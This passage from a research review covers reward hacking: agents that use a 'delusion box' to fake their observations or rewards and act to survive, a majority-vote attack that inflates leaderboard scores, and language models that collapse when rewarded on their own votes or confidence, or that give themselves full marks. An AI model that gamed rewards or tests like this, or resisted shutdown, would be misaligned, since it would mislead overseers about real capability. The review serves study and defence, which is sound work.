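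### The delusion box

In the encryption example, the agent still observes its surroundings accurately, but it could take a more direct route and change the observations themselves. Ring and Orseau modelled this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which stands between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the output. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

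Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with such a box. They based all four on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number contained in its observations | Sets the number to its maximum |
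| Goal-seeking | Early success at a goal, judged from its observations | Displays the shortest sequence that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Displays a sequence that it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the possible environments it has ruled out | Does not use it consistently |

The agents may use the box without being certain that it exists. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it doesn't use the box. By Ring and Orseau's formula, it will use the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is two-thirds, even if it assumes that it would earn the maximum in any world that has no box. For the goal-seeking agent, a probability of just over 1 in 128 is enough if the box can display success in three steps and the real route takes ten.

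The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still observe its environment. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace the observations it is trying to predict, so it can no longer see the environment. This is an extreme version of the forecaster's move to the desert, because the agent creates easily predicted observations instead of having to find them.

The agent also discovers early that it can use the box. An ideal predictor makes about −log ρ errors before it has learned its environment, where ρ is the weight it initially gave that environment. Together, the environments with a box have more weight than the true environment alone, so the agent needs fewer errors to learn that it has a box than to learn how the world beyond the box works. It therefore stops observing that world before it can understand it.

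The knowledge-seeking agent instead seeks observations that it could not have predicted. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds that all contain a box and differ in three yes-or-no facts. An agent that guesses each fact before looking it up will be wrong about half the time. The prediction-seeking agent avoids those errors by having the box display zeros forever. The zeros are worthless to the knowledge-seeking agent because they would appear in all eight worlds and so rule none out. Looking up the facts cuts the possibilities from eight to four, then two, then one.

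Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has secured its maximum reward, it behaves as if its only aim were to survive. The prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to avoid danger, but every new piece of information risks a prediction error. The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to stay alive, but it still has to find things out.

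Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Their case is weaker than the formal notation suggests, because they argue it for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs. It also notes that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialized utility function, which is little help to a designer who wants an agent to do something else.

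*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the result also depends on the box being unable to generate observations at random. If the agent could fill the box with real coin tosses, each toss would rule out every environment that had predicted the other side, and the agent could watch coins for ever while its score kept improving. This is the noisy-TV problem again. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed a knowledge-seeking agent for worlds with real randomness and showed that it does not treat noise as information.

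Ring and Orseau didn't include an agent that maximizes compression progress. Such an agent would gain nothing from a display of zeros, but it could still use the box if its computing power is limited. It could have the box read a key from a part of the world the agent hasn't looked at, display a row of 1s encrypted with that key, and show the key a little later. The argument that the knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box applies only to an agent that can work out everything its own program might display.

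## 2014 to 2019: what repeated use does to a test set

The exploits of compression progress all depended on data that the agent chose or produced. A designer can remove that control by scoring the agent on a fixed test panel that it can't see or alter. But the agent must still receive its score for the score to work as a reward. Between 2014 and 2019, computer scientists worked out how much harm the scores alone can do. They were thinking of human researchers, who call a test panel a *test set* or a *holdout* and often use the same one for years.

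### Models fixed in advance

A panel gives a reliable score to a model that nobody has adjusted to it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this case. Suppose someone fixes k models before drawing a panel of n items, and each model's loss on an item lies between 0 and 1. The chance that any of the k panel losses is more than ε away from the true loss is at most

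2k · e^(−2nε²)

The number of models matters little here. With a panel of 4,000 items, we can be 95% sure that a single model's score is within 2.1 percentage points of its true value. With the same confidence, all the scores are within 3.6 points for a thousand models and within 4.7 points for a million.

The bound no longer applies under *adaptive reuse*, where someone chooses the next model based on earlier scores on the same panel. Those scores depend on which items happen to be in the panel, so the next model also depends on that selection, even if its designer has never seen the items.

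### A high score from coin tosses

Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with a simple attack on a competition. The organizers hold n hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and report the accuracy of any list of guesses. The attacker

1. submits k random lists of guesses,
2. keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and
3. submits a final list that takes the majority vote of the kept lists on each item.

A random list matches half of n labels on average, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Lists that score above 1/2 are on average about 0.8 standard deviations above it, so their average accuracy is 1/2 + 0.4/√n. With 4,000 labels, this is 50.63%.

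This tiny advantage grows when the lists vote. The attacker keeps about k/2 lists, and on any given item each of them is right with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n, independently of the others. The average number of correct votes is therefore 0.2k/√n more than half, while chance moves the count by about 0.35√k. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.56√(k/n), which is how many standard deviations the correct answer is ahead. The panel accuracy of the final list is then about

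Φ(0.56 √(k/n)) ≈ 1/2 + 0.22 √(k/n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation on the right holds while k is well below n. To get the same gain on a panel twice as large, the attacker needs twice as many submissions.

With k = 1,000 random lists and n = 4,000 items, the attacker keeps about 500 lists, and on a typical item 253 of them are right, give or take 11. The majority vote of these lists is right on 61% of the items, while the best of the 1,000 lists would score only about 52.6%. The vote's accuracy rises to 71% with 4,000 submitted lists and to 96% with 40,000.

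The attacker learns nothing about the task and never looks at the items. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the reported score. On the other 8,000, the final list was right about half the time, as random guesses would be. If the attacker's reward had been the fall in its panel error, it would have received 0.11 over its thousand submissions with no true improvement. Mittal and Gupta's 2026 attack on a progress reward exploits the same weakness.

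This attack takes only one adaptive step. The attacker could have fixed the thousand random lists in advance, so their scores are all close to the truth, and only the final list's score is badly wrong. Moderate rounding doesn't prevent it. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain still grows as √(k/n) when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here. At the time, the competition website Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places.

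### How many questions a panel can answer

The organizers could add noise to each score, or compute it in some cleverer way. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves a limit on such methods. The questions it covers are about the average of a yes-or-no property over the target distribution, such as how often a particular model is wrong. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the number that a method can answer accurately from a panel grows exponentially with n. But when each question may depend on earlier answers, no method that runs in a reasonable time can stay accurate on more than about n³ of them. The proof assumes that secure encryption is possible, as most cryptographers believe.

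In their proof, an analyst recovers the hidden panel one item at a time. The questions come from a *fingerprinting code*, a tool invented to trace pirated copies of digital content. Accurate answers to about n² of these questions reveal one item of the panel. The analyst then leaves that item out of later questions and repeats the process, so about n rounds reveal almost the whole panel. The analyst can then easily find a question that the method answers wrongly. The proof uses encryption because the wording of the questions might otherwise reveal something about the distribution beyond the method's own n items.

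Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n² adaptive questions. This is close to the best possible result, because efficient methods that add noise can answer about that many. Reporting the plain panel average is much worse, since the majority vote already causes a large error when k is a fraction of n. For a panel of 4,000, n² is 16 million, but the theorems describe how the limit grows and don't give an exact figure for any one panel.

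The result concerns the worst case, an analyst who knows the true distribution and is trying to make the method fail. It also applies only to methods that must answer every question accurately, so it doesn't rule out methods with a weaker requirement.

### Releasing less

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a *reusable holdout* that mostly tells analysts what they already know. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, holds a training set, which the analyst can also see, and a hidden panel. For each model that the analyst submits, it

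1. computes the model's average score on the training set and on the panel,
2. returns the training score if the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise,
3. otherwise returns the panel score with fresh noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget, and
4. stops answering when the budget is used up.

In the second step, the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted the training set, a single bit of information. In the third step, the noise hides the effect of any one panel item on the answer, so the analyst can't build a model that fits those items. This property, called *differential privacy*, was originally developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Thresholdout can handle a number of models exponential in n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because an analyst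 who kept submitting models that overfit would reach that limit.

The majority vote fails against it. A random list of guesses scores close to 50% on both sets, and with 4,000 items in each, the two scores seldom differ by as much as 4 points. So the attacker almost always receives the training score, which contains no information about the hidden labels.

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on an analyst who is careless but not malicious. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half in the training set and half in the panel. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label, checks each correlation on the panel, and keeps those that have the same sign and are large enough on both sets. A classifier then takes a vote of the 500 strongest. The analyst's method is much the same as the majority vote, but many researchers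 would regard it as good practice. With an ordinary panel, the classifier scored over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% because the labels were random. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the 0.04 threshold of the true accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work under looser settings but doesn't test the guarantee.

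Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the *Ladder*, needs no training set. It keeps a record of the lowest panel loss so far. If a new model's loss is lower than the record by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder rounds the new loss to a multiple of η, reports it, and makes it the new record. Otherwise, it repeats the old record, so the analyst can't tell whether the new model was slightly better or much worse.

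This protects the panel because it limits how many different histories of feedback the analyst could receive. Each history determines the analyst's next model, so all the models that could ever arise form a list that we could have written down in advance, and the bound for fixed models applies to that list. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by a step of η only about 1/η times, so we can describe a history by recording when those improvements happened and what the new records were. For 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.1, this takes about 180 bits. If the organizers instead report exact scores on a panel of 4,000, each score can take 4,001 values and the history takes about 12,000 bits, three times as many as it takes to write down every hidden label.

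With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with k, the number of submissions. This bound is loose for small panels, but the method did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt attacked a version that uses a significance test to set its step size, and adapted the attack to combine the lists that broke the record. Each new record makes the next one harder to set, so k random lists break it only about log k times. The final score was no further from the true score than the best of k random lists would be by chance.

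The Ladder avoids the hardness result by giving a reliable figure only for the best model so far. A participant with several accounts can get around it by collecting a separate history on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that increasing the panel size in proportion to the number of accounts is enough to compensate. Two later methods release even less than the Ladder. The method in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) returns a single bit, and REUSE, from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), returns only the decision to accept or reject a change.

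### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two public test sets for almost ten years, with none of these protections. The test sets came from CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. In theory, the researchers' reported progress could have been largely an illusion.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew fresh images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. They then tested a decade of published models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than the roughly 1 point that chance would explain.

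Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, the later models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen more scores. The best ImageNet model beat AlexNet, a much older network, by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

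Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They had asked paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given category. On a test set of the images that workers picked most often, the models scored 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet images. On a test set of images that workers picked as often as the originals, the models scored 12 points lower than on the originals. Every image in both sets had a correct label, so a small difference in how people select images can affect scores more than years of reuse.

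The study can't rule out overfitting altogether. According to the paper, reuse might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. A harder test set also tends to spread out models that were bunched near 100% on the old one, so a slope above 1 could hide a small amount of overfitting.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle's competitions avoid the problem of harder images because the site splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, the paper that began this line of research, cited Kaggle as clear evidence of harm, reporting that comparing the two scores frequently revealed significant overfitting.

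Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made that comparison systematically in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They studied 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, the submissions' public and private scores were nearly equal, and the organizers of that one confirmed that their split was not properly random.

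Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top 10% of submissions separately. In the four largest competitions, the typical gap was about 1 point or less. One of these, a speech recognition contest, received 24,263 submissions and had only 3,171 public test examples. By the formula above, a single attacker with that many submissions could score 94% in a two-class task by guessing at random. But the leaders' public scores in the contest were, if anything, slightly too low.

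Some overfitting probably occurred. A stricter statistical test showed more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with test sets this big, even a negligible gap can be statistically significant. Apart from the badly split contest, the competitions with the largest average gaps had either a very small public or private test set (90 examples in one case) or data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

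### Why people overfit less than they could

Blum and Hardt suggested one explanation before either study. If researchers pay attention to a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, they are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

This works less well when a benchmark scores models on many tasks and users can weight the tasks as they like. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies such benchmarks. For a fixed number of tasks, the panel size needed to track the best model under every weighting grows only as log k. If the number of tasks grows in proportion to log k, the panel has to grow as √k, as it would without the Ladder's restriction. Allouah and Duchi also ran a majority-vote attack on four language-model benchmarks, using random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each prompt. When the attacker saw scores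 only for submissions that no earlier one had dominated across the tasks, it came first on the reused test set, but not on fresh data, in 95% of trials. When it saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

Another explanation is that researchers keep testing similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When one model scores too high by chance, similar models do too, so testing a hundred similar models gives fewer chances of a misleading score than testing a hundred unrelated ones. Under the usual bound, ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to score about 257,000 models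 to within 1 percentage point if the models are fixed in advance. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold. The benefit is less certain when models are chosen in response to earlier scores, because the theorem then needs an assumption about every model the researchers might have tried.

Having many categories may also make overfitting harder, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The majority vote relies on random guesses that are right half the time, but with a thousand categories a random guess is right once in a thousand.

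Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, consider how briefly one can describe a successful model to an expert who has never seen its test scores. If a few lines about its architecture and training are enough, only a few models could have come from a description that short, and the bound for fixed models applies to all of them. The winning list in the majority-vote attack has no such description, because it depends on which of a thousand random lists scored above 50%. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 on AI agents that do machine-learning research, and found that short prompts were usually enough to reproduce the agents' results.

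Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations are true together. But the explanations mostly describe the habits of people who were trying to solve the task, and whose submissions Kaggle limited. Automated searches have fewer such habits. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that search for a model's best settings by trying many and comparing their validation scores. It found no overtuning, its term for tuning too closely to those scores, in about 60% of the searches, but overtuning did occur in the rest. A learning agent whose reward is its panel score is even less like these competitors, because training reinforces whatever raises that score, whether it is a better model or a vote among random guesses.

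## Since 2024: language models rewarded on their own votes, confidence and grades

A test panel needs correct answers, and for hard problems these can be expensive or impossible to get. Developers who train a language model to reason usually use an answer key. They sample several solutions to a maths problem, compare each final answer with the key, and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Since 2024, many researchers have tried to compute the reward from the model's own output instead, so the model supplies both the answers and the standard for judging them.

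### Votes, entropy and self-certainty

A common replacement for the key is the majority vote. If the model writes N solutions to a question, each solution y earns

r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most frequent of the N, and 0 otherwise

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues used this reward in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer.

Confidence rewards need no vote. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy reward is

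r(y) = −(average entropy of these forecasts over the solution)

This reward reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain of every next token. A similar reward is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, which is minus its log loss on them. A falling log loss is normally a sign of learning, but here the model is predicting its own text, so it can lower the loss by writing text that is easy to predict, much as the forecaster lowered her loss by moving to the desert.

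*Self-certainty* measures how far each forecast is from giving every token the same probability:

r(y) = average over the solution of KL(U ‖ forecast)

where U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 bits when the forecast is 50:50, 2.33 bits at 99:1 and 3.98 bits at 99.9:0.1. Over that last step, the entropy reward only rises from −0.08 to −0.01. Self-certainty has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely.

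None of these rewards depends on a fixed loss, which is the common cause of the failures below.

### A question with two answers

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability 0.4 and the wrong one with probability 0.6. If the model samples many answers, the wrong one wins the vote almost every time, so the average reward is 0.6 and the accuracy is 0.4. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer.

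| Rounds of training | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

If the right answer had started at 0.6 instead, the reward would have gone through the same values, and accuracy would have risen with it. Someone who sees only the reward can't tell the two cases apart.

When the vote uses few samples, the right answer can win by chance. With nine samples, it wins the first vote about 27% of the time, and a few early wins could put it ahead permanently. On average, though, training still moves the model towards the wrong answer.

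### The sharpening theorem

He et al. prove a general version of this result for the vote reward. They use a standard training objective, the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. For a fixed vote, the best policy under this objective multiplies the current model's odds of giving the majority answer by e^(1/β). A single training step moves the model only part of the way to that policy.

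The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every step covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the best policy. The probability of the majority answer then approaches 1, and late in training the probability of all other answers shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. If every step covered the full distance, that factor would be e^(−1/β), or one half in the example above. The final model gives only the answer that won the first vote, right or wrong. This is called *sharpening* because it makes the model's already likely answers more likely.

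To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer to each problem started with between 7% and 15% of the samples and remained the most common throughout. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and was at least 98.5% by step 50.

For the other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. The sketch covers rewards that increase with the probability the model gives a solution. Self-certainty isn't one of these, because it depends on how peaked the model's forecasts are, not on whether the model then wrote the tokens it favoured. Self-certainty also pushes the model towards confident forecasts, but the sketch doesn't show the eventual result.

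### The rise and the fall

He et al. used the vote reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. They tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first it did as well as a model trained with the answer key, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising.

They also tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of solutions that received the reward the answer key would have given them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable rewards, reports that in one of these runs reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass through the problems.

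Reward accuracy can be high even when most majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a TTRL run in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the rewards were. Most wrong solutions disagreed with the wrong majority, so they correctly received no reward. Sharpening removes this disagreement. If training made every vote unanimous without changing any winner, every solution would be rewarded, including those to the 63% of questions where the majority answer is wrong, and reward accuracy would fall from 92% to 37%.

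He et al. tried five rewards and varied four training settings for each. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable training on votes collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Taking more samples makes a vote more reliable, but it also made the model collapse sooner. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted the full training pass.

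The five rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority vote and self-certainty got worse slowly and lasted longest.
- The probability of the whole solution led to very short answers. This reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so if each has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003.
- The entropy reward and the average log-probability led to repetition. If a solution has 20 tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit, adding 180 repeated tokens that the model finds completely predictable cuts the average to 0.1 bits.

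Self-certainty is a partial exception to the rise and fall. In several settings, training with it stayed stable but improved the model little, although Gupta and Joshi list longer runs that collapsed. In one study they cite, a frozen copy of the model computed self-certainty, and the model in training learned to exploit that copy by about step 100. When the scorer changed along with the model, training stayed stable for all 150 steps of the run. Freezing the scorer keeps the confidence measure constant but doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

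*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming when it tested four confidence rewards on a coding benchmark. The rewards helped early in training, but longer training risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

### What sharpening leaves unexplained

The theorem explains the rising reward better than the falling accuracy. If the majority answer to every question never changed, the model would end up right on exactly the questions that the first vote got right. Most models would improve, because a vote is usually more accurate than a single sample. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that He and colleagues tested, answered 33% of a set of competition problems correctly with a vote of two samples and 51% with a vote of 1,024.

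Yet a model's accuracy can end up far below that of its first majority vote. He et al. count a model as collapsed when its reward accuracy drops below 1%, meaning that its answers to nearly every question are almost unanimous and wrong. All seven models they tested collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps, under settings chosen to speed up the process. Many questions must have lost a correct majority during training. The theorem's first assumption held when the model trained on one question at a time, but it fails when thousands of questions share the same weights.

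Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, observed that as accuracy fell, the model gave fewer and fewer different final answers, until it gave the same one to every question in a batch and even across batches. A model that does this gets the full vote reward without using the question. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of that study's runs, the accuracy of the sampled solutions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

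Ye and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving the answer tokens out of the update, so that training changes only the reasoning before them. On three models, their method brought the average score across nine benchmarks to within 0.7 points of training with the answer key. Training on the plain vote scored 0.6 to 2.9 points below training with the key, even at its best checkpoint before any collapse.

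### Small sets of questions

He and colleagues found that one reliable way to avoid collapse was to train on few problems. They trained the model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In repeated runs, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

In a more extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the first majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, although the vote reward on these problems had kept rising. The model's scores on other competition problems still improved. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. By the end of training, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

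They conclude that these rewards are safe for test-time training, where the set of questions is usually small. In their test, a model trained on 40 competition problems improved on those problems and on a second set.

But average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some questions falls. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each question separately while three models trained on their own votes. Overall, the models could already reliably solve 44.5% of the questions. Accuracy dropped on 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the share of questions where accuracy dropped varied widely by model, from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

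"Lost" is probably too strong a word for the 21.6% of problems that Gupta and Joshi apply it to. In Lin and colleagues' main results, the Llama model's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had completely lost 53.8% of the questions, it could have scored at most 46.2%. Some of the drops must therefore have been partial, while the model became more reliable on questions it could already solve.

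On the questions that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues found that the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next can serve as a warning sign, and measuring it requires no answer key. This share rises while no answer has a secure majority and falls once one does, before the damage shows in test scores. Their method uses this signal to weaken or skip risky updates. It raised the average score of each of the three models by 2.1 to 5.1 points over plain TTRL.

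### Why wrong votes can still help

He et al. report that training a model on its own votes raised its accuracy above that of its first vote, which sharpening each question separately can't do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 51% of the AIME 2024 competition problems right with a vote of 1,024 samples. After training, it got 68% right with single samples.

This result needs caution because there were only 30 problems, and the model may have seen some of them before. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the same model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. In another study, random rewards raised its score on that benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Since random rewards can produce most of the gain that correct rewards do, a gain from voting is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes.

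*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect such gains. Each training step adds up the weight changes computed from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to the model. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and matters only if many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

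Suppose a batch has 256 questions and 30% of the votes are wrong. If each correct vote moves the model one unit in a shared direction, the 179 correct votes move it 179 units. If each wrong vote moves it one unit in a random direction, the 77 wrong votes mostly cancel, adding up to about √77, or 9 units, and turn the update by about 3 degrees. If the wrong votes instead all move it in the same direction, at right angles to the correct one, they add up to 77 units and turn the update by 23 degrees. Larger batches shrink the first error towards zero but don't change the second.

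Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the update from majority votes with the direction of the update from the answer key on five models. Their score is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. After they corrected for the limited number of questions, the score was between 1.00 and 1.01 on every model, with values above 1 due to sampling error. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

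| Reward | Rewards that differ from the key | Agreement with the key's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Key with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Key with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |

Random errors left the direction unchanged, but the same number of errors did great harm when they followed a rule that rewarded short wrong answers and penalized long right ones. Self-certainty falls short because it favours the same kind of solution on every question, partly because of its length. Correcting for length raised its score to 0.969.

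Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After training on votes for other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. So training on votes can correct wrong answers to questions outside the training set.

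Training with the answer key still raised accuracy more than training on votes. Across all of MATH-500, the accuracy of single samples rose by 23.7 points with the vote reward and 26.2 with the key, so votes produced most of the key's improvement. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the vote reward and to 84.5% with the key, so here votes produced only about a quarter of the improvement.

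### Where the two accounts disagree

The main disagreement is about questions on which the majority answer is wrong. He and colleagues expect training to reinforce the error, while Wilson and colleagues expect the other questions in the batch to outweigh it. Each group's evidence comes from a setting that favours its own account. He and colleagues trained on 25 questions one at a time, so each question's own vote determined the entire update, and the model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse on only three. Wilson and colleagues examined one batch of 256 questions, of which 76 had a wrong majority, and found that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those 76.

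The experiments also differ in length. Wilson and colleagues' 20 steps used 5,120 questions. The run in which reward accuracy fell to 0.48 used more than three times as many, so Wilson and colleagues may have stopped training before a similar decline. Their run already showed some warning signs. The gap between the vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while it barely changed in the run with the answer key. Over the nine steps they measured, errors also accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

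The two accounts suggest opposite precautions. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, because errors may build up when the same questions are repeated. In He and colleagues' experiments, the stable runs repeated 32 questions hundreds of times, and the runs with thousands of different questions collapsed.

One way to reconcile them is that errors start out independent and become shared as training continues. A model that gives the same answer to every question makes the same error everywhere, which is the kind Wilson and colleagues expect to be harmful. But they did not follow any run through a collapse, so this is a conjecture. Their result supports using votes for a short period with large batches, but a rising vote reward is still not evidence of learning, because it also rises during a collapse.

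Under either account, a little outside information should help, and Gupta and Joshi describe two studies where it did. One used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to test the majority answer before rewarding it. One of the study's three models averaged 35.40 with this method and 35.56 when trained with the answer key. The other study used correct answers for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully but not when they picked them at random.

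### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a simpler arrangement than voting, which requires several samples to agree. The model writes an answer, grades it between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. They call the resulting behaviour *wireheading*, a term for manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The model can do this without tampering with anything, because its grade is the reward by design.

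Suppose honest work can earn at most 0.8 on average. The model can always give itself a grade of 1 instead, which earns at least 0.2 more, and doing so now doesn't prevent it from doing so again later. Africa and Ting prove that a model maximizing its reward will therefore always give itself full marks, regardless of the quality of its answer or how much it values future rewards.

The proof describes the best policy, which a short training run might not find. Africa and Ting therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, the model gave no grade and an outside measure set the reward. In the second, the model graded itself but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarizing a news article in one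 sentence.

Summarization gave the clearest result. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while accuracy, measured as overlap with the wording of a reference summary, was about 0.05. With the outside reward, accuracy was about 0.20. A good summary can score low on this measure, but the comparison between conditions is still informative.

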